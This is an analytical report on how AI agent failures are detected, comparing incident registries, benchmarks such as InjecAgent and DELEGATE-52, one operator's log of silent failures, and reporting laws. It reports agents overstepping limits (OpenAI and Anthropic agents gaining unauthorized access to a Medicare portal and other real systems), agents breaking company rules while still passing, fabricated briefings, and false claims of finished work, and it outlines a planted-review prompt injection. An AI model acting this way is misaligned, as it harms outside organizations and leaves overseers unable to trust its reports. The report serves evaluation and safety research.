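Public sources are even less informative about safeguards. In 390 of the 487 records, or 80 per cent, the source does not establish whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues code these cases as unknown, because a safeguard may have existed even if the report does not mention one. They also found too little information to analyze whether anyone could undo the agent's action or how much money the failure cost.

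This is partly because controls that work seldom make news. If an approval step stops 990 of every 1,000 harmful actions, the public may hear about a few of the ten that get through but almost never about the rest, so a collection of reports could make a very good control look useless. Checks that catch silent errors inside a company go unreported for the same reason, so designers will learn little about them from the registry.

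### Accidents that attack tests omit

Incident reports can still reveal gaps in controlled tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for prompt injection. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks the agent for reviews of a dentist, and a planted review contains an instruction to book an appointment.

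Kumar and colleagues matched the tools in these tests to the registry's 12 product categories and found that the tests covered three: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. The match is approximate because InjecAgent runs its simulated tools in a generic test program rather than in real products, but this does not affect the more important result. Every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 safety failures without one, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked an agent to publish.

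An agent could therefore resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a live database while trying to help its owner. Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent to measure resistance to one kind of attack, so a high score is not proof of general safety. Designers can't use the number of accidents in the registry to decide how many accident tests to write, but a single well-documented accident is enough to justify adding a test.

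The altered spreadsheet would be missing from both collections, since it involved neither an attacker nor a public source. A test could catch that kind of error if the tester kept the correct figures and compared them with the agent's finished file.

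## Controlled tests that check for silent harm

A tester who keeps the original sales spreadsheet can find the four altered figures in seconds, whether or not anyone has complained. She knows the agent changed them because only the agent touched the copy. She also knows how many runs went well, so she can calculate an error rate.

Many tests give up part of this advantage by checking only whether the agent did what the user asked. An agent asked to add a column of totals passes if the column is there, even if it altered four figures elsewhere. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier tests of document work and found that only one, DELEGATE-52, explicitly checked whether unrelated content was preserved.

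### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well language models preserve documents that they edit repeatedly. The test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Normally an expert would have to write out the correct result of every edit, which would be very expensive across 52 fields. The researchers avoided this by making every edit reversible. The model follows one instruction to make a change and a second to undo it, so a perfect model ends up with the original document.

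One of the documents is a real ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. In one task, the model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files into a single ledger in date order. If the model copied a $48 taxi fare as $84 during the split, the merged ledger would still have the right number of entries in the right order, and a treasurer who skimmed it would probably accept it. A program that compares it with the original would find the wrong amount.

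The program first breaks both documents into their meaningful parts, using rules written for each domain. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40 per cent of the score, steps for 40 per cent and tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg makes no difference. If s is the original and ŝₖ is the document after k interactions, the reconstruction score is

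RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ)

where sim runs from 0 to 1, usually written as a percentage.

Laban and colleagues built 310 of these work environments, about six per domain. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), five to ten reversible tasks, and some related files that the model does not need. The model makes ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Unlike InjecAgent, the test has no attacker, so any damage comes from the model's own mistakes.

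The method misses some of those mistakes. If the model puts the taxi fare in the file for office supplies but copies the entry correctly, merging the files removes the error and the model gets a perfect score. A model could also get one by leaving the document unchanged. To find out how often models took such shortcuts, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8 per cent of the steps, but only part of it in 16.7 per cent. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may make the models look slightly better than they are.

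### The size and kind of the damage

Twelve of the 19 models were from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The table shows the three best models and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o.

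| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 per cent of document content by the end of the test, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50 per cent. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a domain if it scored at least 98 per cent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains.

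Most of the damage behind the 25 per cent average came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip, so the average does not describe a typical document. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62 per cent of runs had no critical failure, while some of the rest went badly wrong. Rare, large errors are easy to miss by spot-checking. Only 6.5 per cent of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. If the failures are independent, a user who checked five such results would have about a 71 per cent chance of finding none (0.935⁵ ≈ 0.71).

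Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption, in 38 domains where a program could count the main items, such as ledger entries. If c is the share of the original number of items still present and s is the reconstruction score, then

deletion = 1 − c

corruption = c − s

Suppose a model is given a ledger with 100 entries and returns one with 95, which scores 80 per cent. Deletion accounts for 5 points of the 20-point loss and corruption for 15. This split is approximate because a model that drops one real entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged.

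Deletion caused 70 to 73 per cent of the damage by the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent of the damage by the two Claude models. If these shares held in all 52 domains, deletion would account for about 60 points of GPT-4o's loss and 6 or 7 points of Claude Opus 4.6's. The loss from corruption would differ much less, at about 24 points for GPT-4o and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because a model that deletes most of a document leaves little to corrupt. Even so, better models seem to cause far less of the damage that a user would notice from a file's length, but only slightly less of the damage that takes careful reading to find. The number of complaints could therefore fall faster than the amount of harm.

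The mix of errors also differs from that in developers' complaints, where Al Hasan and Biswas found far more destructive operations than cases of data corruption. However, counts of complaints cannot be compared directly with shares of a document score.

No user read the documents in DELEGATE-52, so the abstract's claim that the errors "silently corrupt documents" is partly an inference, though there is some indirect evidence for it. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how similar the original and returned versions were in meaning. Where the two versions were within 20 per cent of each other in length, the correlation between its ratings and the domain-specific scores was only 0.47, where 1 means the same ranking. Automated judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. A person might do better, but an ordinary user would often have only the edited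 version.

### Document length, tools and repeated editing

GPT-5.4 did more damage to longer documents. Laban and colleagues made versions of five documents at six lengths and gave the model the same tasks for each. After two interactions, it scored 97.3 per cent on the versions of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 per cent on those of about 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9 per cent. The gap grew from about 7 points to more than 31, so a short test would have understated the effect of document length.

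A short test can also mislead someone who is choosing a model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 per cent after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 per cent after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, the damage continued more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60 per cent. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 finished about 20 points lower when it rotated through different tasks than when it repeated the same edit and its reversal.

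In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a simple agent program with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points, although GPT-5.4 lost only 3. Code lets an agent change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but the models usually rewrote files by hand even when they could have used it. The tools also gave them two to five times as much text to process. DELEGATE-52 excludes tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the tools had fewer chances to help.

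### How far the results apply to current products

In May 2026, after the paper had attracted attention, the same three researchers published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and say it did not measure whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied. They also say that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. Microsoft sells AI that edits office documents, so it has an interest in this defence, and the note includes no measurements of how well such products perform. The qualification is still fair, and the original paper had already acknowledged that its agent program was basic.

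Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence that the software around a model matters. Their test has 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, text documents, slides and PDFs. For each task, a program checks that the requested change was made and that specified content outside the request is intact. GPT-5.5 passed 67 per cent of the tasks when it worked through Codex, a coding agent that can write and run scripts, with additional written guidance on handling documents. It passed 14 per cent with a fixed set of document tools. This is consistent with the result for tools in DELEGATE-52, which compared using tools with writing out plain text without them.

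An agent can fail a DocOps task by leaving the requested change undone, which is not necessarily a silent harm. But Jiang and colleagues identify destructive editing as one of three common causes of failure, along with losing track of the document's overall state and accepting plausible results without checking them. Success on complex spreadsheet tasks fell almost to zero, since one edit can break formulas elsewhere in the file.

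Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5.4, the newest model in DELEGATE-52. The eight highest-ranked models in Epoch AI's public catalog, *Models*, all came out later. On a different task, preparing neuroscience data for reuse, *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models had already improved from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent on DELEGATE-52 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The 25 per cent figure therefore describes models from early 2026 and may well be too high for current ones.

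### Broken rules in runs that scored full marks

A test that looked only at the customer's final balance would pass the agent that split a refund to avoid asking for approval. To catch the breach, the tester has to compare the agent's steps with the company's rules. According to *SkillHarness* (2026), ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents, does this by checking every action against the website's rules and checking the final page separately.

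Many tests don't check the steps an agent takes. τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service work, scores its retail tasks mainly on the final state of the shop's database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail runs for two rules that the scoring did not explicitly cover. The agent had to confirm the customer's identity before accessing product information, and it could not change an order's address after changing the items.

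The agent broke the identity rule in 17 runs and still received full marks in 13 of them. In 11 runs it changed an address after changing the items, and it received full marks in 9 of those. If these were all different runs, scoring only success would have missed the breach in 22 of 28, or 79 per cent. Most of the missed breaches were steps done in the wrong order. The final database looks the same whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before or after looking up the product.

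These 28 runs are 2 per cent of the total, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules, because the audit checked only two rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a broader relabelling of runs on a related test, τ³-bench. It found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash (75 per cent) and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B (93 per cent). Another model, GLM-5.2, had at least one violation in 8 of 60 runs (13 per cent) on ClawsBench, a test of office work. The runs involved different models and tasks, so the number of rules checked cannot explain the whole difference. These counts also combine successful and unsuccessful runs, so they do not show how many breaches a score based only on task success would have missed.

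*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports compliance and success separately for agents that work with customer records. Its 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, each run 16 times, produced 2,640 trials. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 2,408 of them (91.2 per cent) and broke at least one in the other 232. Most failures on these tasks came from unfinished work rather than forbidden actions. Unfinished work can also inflate the compliance rate, because an agent that gives up before changing anything will usually break no prohibition. A buyer needs both figures, and ideally the number of successful runs that also broke a rule.

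### Private data used in ordinary tasks

An agent can also complete a task correctly while sharing more personal information than the task needs. *AgentDAM* (2025) tested whether web agents follow data minimization, the principle that an agent should use sensitive information only if the task requires it. The agents often failed to do this, even on simple tasks where nobody was trying to trick them. A score based only on task completion would have counted a correctly completed form as a success even if the agent had also entered unnecessary personal information.

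*AgentLeak* (2026) examines systems in which several agents work together. In one task, a user asks the agents to schedule a follow-up appointment based on a patient's lab results and arrange insurance with the billing department. Each scenario lists private facts, such as diagnoses and social security numbers, and specifies which ones the agents may share, so testers can check what each agent sent against the list. The lists contain almost ten times as many prohibited facts as permitted ones.

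The test covers seven channels through which information could leak, including messages between agents and the memory they share. For example, the scheduling agent might send the patient's full diagnosis to the billing agent, which needed only an insurance number. The appointment would still be correct and the confirmation message would contain nothing private, so neither the patient nor a tester who read only that message would know about the leak.

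*PrivacyFlow* (2026) includes a larger test, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. Its pass rate is the share of final actions in which the scoring detected no leaked information, so the pass rate alone would not show whether one agent had passed a diagnosis to another earlier in a task. The paper also introduces a system for reducing leaks, which sometimes protected privacy by completing only part of a task. A score based only on task success would count these partial completions as failures, and a developer who relied on it might choose an agent that leaked more.

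### What tests miss

Error rates from tests do not transfer directly to everyday use. DELEGATE-52 gives its 52 domains about equal weight, whereas most companies work in only a few of them. If a share uᵢ of a company's editing is in domain i, where the model loses a share dᵢ of each document, the average loss is

Σᵢ uᵢdᵢ

A software firm might do 90 per cent of its editing in Python, with a loss of 1 per cent, and the rest in domains with a loss of 30 per cent. Its average loss would be 3.9 per cent. If the same model were used but the proportions were reversed, the average would be 27.1 per cent. Half the steps in DELEGATE-52 also reverse an earlier edit, which people rarely ask an agent to do ten times in a row.

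Comparisons within a test are more reliable, because the tester can change one thing and keep the rest the same. The experiment with document length is good evidence that longer documents caused more damage under those conditions, though it can't show how much damage occurs in offices. Tests can also establish that a type of failure exists. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), for which people reviewed 1,200 runs by hand, presents its results as evidence that certain policy breaches occur across the models tested, not as an estimate of how often they occur in use.

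Severity is harder to learn from a test, because nobody depends on the result. An agent that looks up a product before confirming a customer's identity may harm nobody. An accountant might correct a wrong taxi fare, or the error might lead to a false expense claim. A tester can measure how far a document differs from the original, but not what would have happened if somebody had relied on it. Incident reports are better evidence of severity, at least for harms that people notice. For example, the founder of PocketOS could describe customers who had lost their bookings.

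Tests also find only the errors that their designers decided to look for. Jiang and colleagues planted 180 errors in correct documents, and their checking program found 174 of them. That is a good result for errors the researchers had thought of, but an agent could still damage something that no check covers. In customer-service tests, the designers may leave whole rules untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to measure this gap. For a policy with N rules, let Tₖ be the number of tasks that would break rule k if the agent did what the user asked. The coverage of the test is

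coverage = (number of rules with Tₖ ≥ K) / N

where K is the number of tasks that the tester considers enough. An airline's policy, for example, might let customers correct a passenger's details but not change the number of passengers. A task that asks the agent to remove a passenger tests that rule. If a policy has 40 rules and the tasks challenge only 10 of them, coverage is 25 per cent for K = 1. The measure can't reveal a harm that the written policy fails to mention.

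Incident reports can reveal failures that no designer expected. To anticipate the PocketOS deletion, a tester would have had to think of leaving an overly powerful token in an unrelated file.

Controlled tests can also miss the same harms that incident reports miss. If testers take their ideas from lists of past incidents, they may never test for a harm that hasn't become public. Slow harms, which incident reports tend to miss, are also hard to test for. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot would not show up in a test that lasts an afternoon. Even the longest runs in DELEGATE-52 had only 100 interactions, which a busy office could exceed in a day.

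## What operators' own records show and how much is disclosed

Operators can record everything their agents do over months of work that people depend on. These records cover longer periods than any controlled test and include failures too small or too embarrassing to reach the news. They also include successful runs, so operators can calculate how often their agents fail, but few publish any of this information.

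An exception is Wei Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal-assistant agent on a single Mac. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures of that system in eight weeks.

### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

The assistant answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, maintains a collection of about 1,100 notes, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to write daily briefings. It went into service in early March 2026. Wu included an incident if it fell between 9 April and 2 June, affected the live system, had a period when every automated check reported no problem, and ended with a full written investigation. Obvious crashes did not qualify.

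The silent periods ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it was using for notes, but the software reserved that filename for its own control messages. While the file contained text, the model answered every message with a short code meaning nothing needed attention. Another component deleted the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing, although each part was working as designed.

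In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system denied scheduled programs access to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. The search took so long partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the scripts recorded as normal. If the main disk had failed during those two months, Wu would have discovered only then that the backup was missing.

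Neither end of the range is a firm limit. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, so 13 hours is not quite the minimum. The system was only about three months old when the study ended, so no silent period could have been much longer than that. A company that has run an agent for two years could have much older undetected errors.

### How an error message became a "platform crisis"

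Every night, one of the assistant's jobs looks for themes that connect about 290 notes. A language model first extracts signals from the notes, and a model then combines the signals into a briefing.

One night, a malformed character in text copied from the web cut short a request to the model, and the server returned an error. The logging program wrote the error to the same place as the signals, so a file meant for themes from the notes filled with error messages. The second-stage model received that file with its usual instruction to find signals that cut across subjects. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models), and the assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine briefing.

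There was no crisis, and no automated check failed. The most important repair changed one line of code to send log messages to a separate channel. A reader who moved a project off Hugging Face because of the briefing would have been harmed but would have had no reason to blame the agent.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system produces false output that looks normal. Wu puts three other incidents in the same class. In one, the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes after a technical alert that was still in the chat history, and the model told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In another, an evening digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's own list of changes.

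Wu introduces the class as four cases of language models turning bad input into fabrications, but the remaining incident fits less well because a simple script wrote the false report. When a weekly review failed to get a response from its language model, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run. The result looked good enough to go unnoticed for weeks. Ordinary software can also produce a plausible false report, although it is less likely to invent a crisis.

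### Who noticed the failures

Wu estimates that people reading the assistant's output eventually caught about 70 per cent of the silent failures. They noticed ordinary things, such as a digest that looked shallow or the previous day's analysis not arriving. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of its rules and settings kept passing during most of the incidents.

This comparison is less damning for automated checks than it looks, because Wu included only silent failures, which leaves out any that a check caught straight away. Wu concedes this for the software tests, but it also affects the 70 per cent, which is a share of the failures that the checks had already missed.

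When Wu went back over the first 15 incidents, the checks that existed beforehand could have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The same rule for including incidents almost guarantees a low number here. It is more informative that in 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added checks after each incident and judged that in 13 cases they would now at least partly block a repeat.

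A check can fail silently by recording a pass without testing anything. Sixty-seven of the system's checks had no effect for months because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field and recorded a pass when that field was empty. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking the system to see whether a new check would fail. An operator's report that all checks passed is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has tested the checks.

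Human readers also catch some failures more easily than others. They can see that a briefing is thin or missing without having the correct version to compare it with, but they would see no sign of the four altered figures in the sales spreadsheet or of the damage to many of the documents in DELEGATE-52. Wu also checked more carefully than most users would, spending 30 minutes a week reading the output as a customer might, and acknowledges that the 70 per cent may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A language model that reviews the previous day's output found some real problems, including a fabrication, but also wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

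### Wu's classes and the categories built from public reports

Wu first sorted the failures by where in the system they occurred, then abandoned that draft because the same fault kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final scheme has five classes, defined by how each error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | How the failure stayed hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The code worked on the development machine but not on the one in use | A monitoring script crashed on unusual text and stayed down for seven days |
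| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The tests rested on the same wrong assumption as the code | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | One part of the software dropped the error or its cause | An exhausted free quota reached the user as an uninformative "Bad Gateway" message |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | False output looked like normal output | The "platform crisis" briefing |
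| E. Missed steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Somebody forgot a step, or the diagnostic tool did not work | The backup that failed for 60 days |

Almost all 22 incidents would fit "failure goes undetected", one of Wang and colleagues' 12 failure modes. A designer could learn from that mode to look for errors sooner, but Wu's classes are more specific about where to look. The designer would respond to class B with tests that use the real file layout, to class D by keeping error messages out of the text that a model reads, and to class E by comparing the list of scheduled jobs with the jobs that actually run. Researchers could hardly draw such distinctions from news reports, because journalists seldom see the code. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, AIID's classifications include the sector, the area of risk, the type of harm and whether the system was in development or use. A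 record with those fields would not show how the error escaped notice.

Public complaints contain some of the same failures. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas found unsupported claims of finished work, which resemble the weekly review's record of a successful run.

Wu's list has no class for unwanted purchases, leaked personal data or broken company rules. The assistant mostly writes to its owner, so it has few opportunities to harm anyone else, and a shop or a hospital would need a different list. Most of the examples are failures of the software around the model, and the agent's own choice of action plays a smaller part in them than in the press cases.

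In most of the incidents Wu recounts, an error message existed but never reached a person in a usable form. Wu counts at least 28 such cases, since some incidents include more than one. The altered spreadsheet would not fit this pattern, because copying a figure wrongly produces no error message. Wu's classes therefore describe lost warnings better than they describe mistakes that never set off a warning.

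Five classes may also not be enough. Wu says the scheme has been stable over the last nine incidents, but a new class accounting for 10 per cent of failures would have a 39 per cent chance of not appearing among nine (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Wu's procedure also required the scheme to change only after two consecutive incidents fitted no class, so a single such incident could have been assigned to an existing class.

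Wu made the classification with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had also helped to build the system, write the investigations and draft the paper. No independent coder checked it, so there is an obvious risk that the account favors the builders' own theory of what went wrong. Wu discloses Claude's role and has published all 22 investigations, so outsiders can check individual cases. Wu also declines to generalize from the frequencies, since they come from one system and one pair of operators, and notes that failures still undetected at the end of the study are missing. The study is good evidence that these kinds of failure exist and of how they escape notice. It provides little evidence about severity, because most of the known consequences were missing or misleading messages to one user.

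### Two developers that searched their old logs

Larger operators rarely publish such a collection, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed individual failures they had found in old records. In both cases, the affected organizations had not noticed the harm.

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing the company's statement, reports that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed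 individual patients' records.

OpenAI itself found the Medicare access. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

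Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. In six of the runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to contact the third.

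| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 19 June, Australian time | The earliest in April |
| Developer found it | By 12 August | 23 and 24 July |
| Developer notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public announcement | 24 September, Australian time, by the prime minister | 30 July, by Anthropic |

The Medicare access took 97 days to become public. It went unnoticed for up to 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 to notify the agency, and the Australian government took 14 more to announce it. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic published its account a week after starting its review. The companies therefore differed far more in how quickly they disclosed the failures than in how long the failures went unnoticed.

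OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Despite this extra time for checking, the first notice contained an apparent error. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among what was retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI also apologized for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

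Some of the delay was on the government's side. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and Information Age found that nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

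Both discoveries came from log reviews prompted by a conspicuous attack. If the Hugging Face attack had failed, the earlier incidents might still be unknown. This also affects any chart of incidents over time, because failures from April and June entered the public record together in the summer and autumn. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organization's news monitor, is dated 1 September although it covers events between April and July. A reader who counted entries by date would see a sudden rise in failures, partly because operators were searching their logs more.

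Operators' records can also show how often a failure occurs. Anthropic reported how many runs it reviewed, so readers can calculate that about 4 in 100,000 ended in unauthorized access to a real organization. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because it comes only from security exercises in which the models were instructed to break into systems and ran without the usual safeguards. The six runs that ended this way were not independent, since four involved the same organization and the same exercise. Anthropic also looked for only one type of failure, so a run in which Claude quietly corrupted a file would not have been counted.

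Both accounts come mainly from the companies involved, and each company has a reputation to protect. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the model's aims match its developers'). It contrasts them with OpenAI's incidents. Anthropic did not name the organizations, which protects them but makes its account harder to check. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's security staff confirmed the weakness.

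Both companies were also reviewing their own tests and still had the records. Customers' records may not last as long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept organizations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for no storage. Under a 30-day limit, the logs of an April failure would have been gone well before 23 July, and Wu could not have reconstructed the start of the backup failure from such logs either. If a company deletes its records before its errors usually come to light, it will find those errors hard to explain, but keeping every conversation for years creates a privacy risk.

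### What the reporting laws cover

Both developers had strong reasons to report the failures, which had affected outside organizations. The company with the altered spreadsheet has no outside party to notify. A legal duty to report could in principle reveal more cases, but existing duties are narrow.

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting requirements. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition omits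 many harms that most people would call serious.

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to a few companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Law | Who must report | Which harms | To whom | Must the reports be published? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No | With the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
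| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | California's government | No | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | New York's government | No | 1 January 2027 |

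An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the European duties for high-risk systems to the two dates in the table, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

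Few of the failures in this comparison would trigger any of these duties. A tool that tidies sales figures is unlikely to count as high-risk, and losing some money on surplus stock is unlikely to count as serious. Wu's assistant would fall outside all four duties. The Medicare case is less clear. SB 53 covers developers like OpenAI, but whether reading aggregate statistics amounts to a security breach or loss of control depends on how narrowly the law defines those terms. Even if SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had to notify California, not Australia.

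*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea as two other jurisdictions with mandates as of November 2025. China's rules require companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, count only the EU and the two American states. The disagreement may be about what qualifies as incident reporting, since a rule on illegal content concerns a system's output more than accidents the system causes.

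None of the four duties in the table would make a company's report public. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine other industries and found that punishing companies conflicts with helping an industry learn, which helps explain why. Companies have a reason to keep quiet if their reports can be used to punish them, so a system meant for learning has to make reporting safe. Aviation separates the two goals by letting pilots and other staff report voluntarily to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. A similar body for AI could collect reports of failures that companies now hide for fear of lawsuits, and publish them without names.

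An incident reporting system would also need information from more than the developers. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison centers, laboratories and several government departments all contribute information because each sees a different part of the harm. A model's developer may know the exact model version involved in the spreadsheet error, but only the company that ordered too much stock knows what the error cost. SB 53 provides a public hotline, which the shopper with the unwanted printer could use, but a customer who doesn't know that an agent leaked her address wouldn't know to call.

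Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a requirement would address the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but would not by itself have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

### Why a duty to report misses undetected harm

A company can only report what it knows. If a share d of harmful events comes to the company's attention, and it reports a share q of those, then the share of all events that it reports is

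d × q

A law can raise q to 1, but the result can never exceed d. For silent harms, d is small.

The invented year used earlier had 100 deletions, 900 unwanted purchases and 9,000 silent corruptions, which left about 15 public records. A new law might require operators to report every harm they knew about. If everyone complied and the government published every report, the database would receive all 100 deletions and all 900 purchases, assuming people noticed each one, traced it to the agent and had a record of it. It would receive only 90 of the corruptions, because people would still detect one in ten, trace a fifth of those to the agent and have surviving records of half of the traced cases.

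With perfect reporting, the database would have 1,090 records. Corruption's share of them would rise only from 6 to 8 per cent, although it accounts for 90 per cent of the harmful events.

The law would still help greatly to show that a category exists. Researchers would have about 90 corruptions to compare instead of probably none or one, which is enough to define a category and perhaps to divide it into subcategories. Operators would have to detect more corruptions to correct the shares. If they noticed half of them instead of a tenth, reports would rise from 90 to 450 and corruption's share from 8 to 31 per cent.

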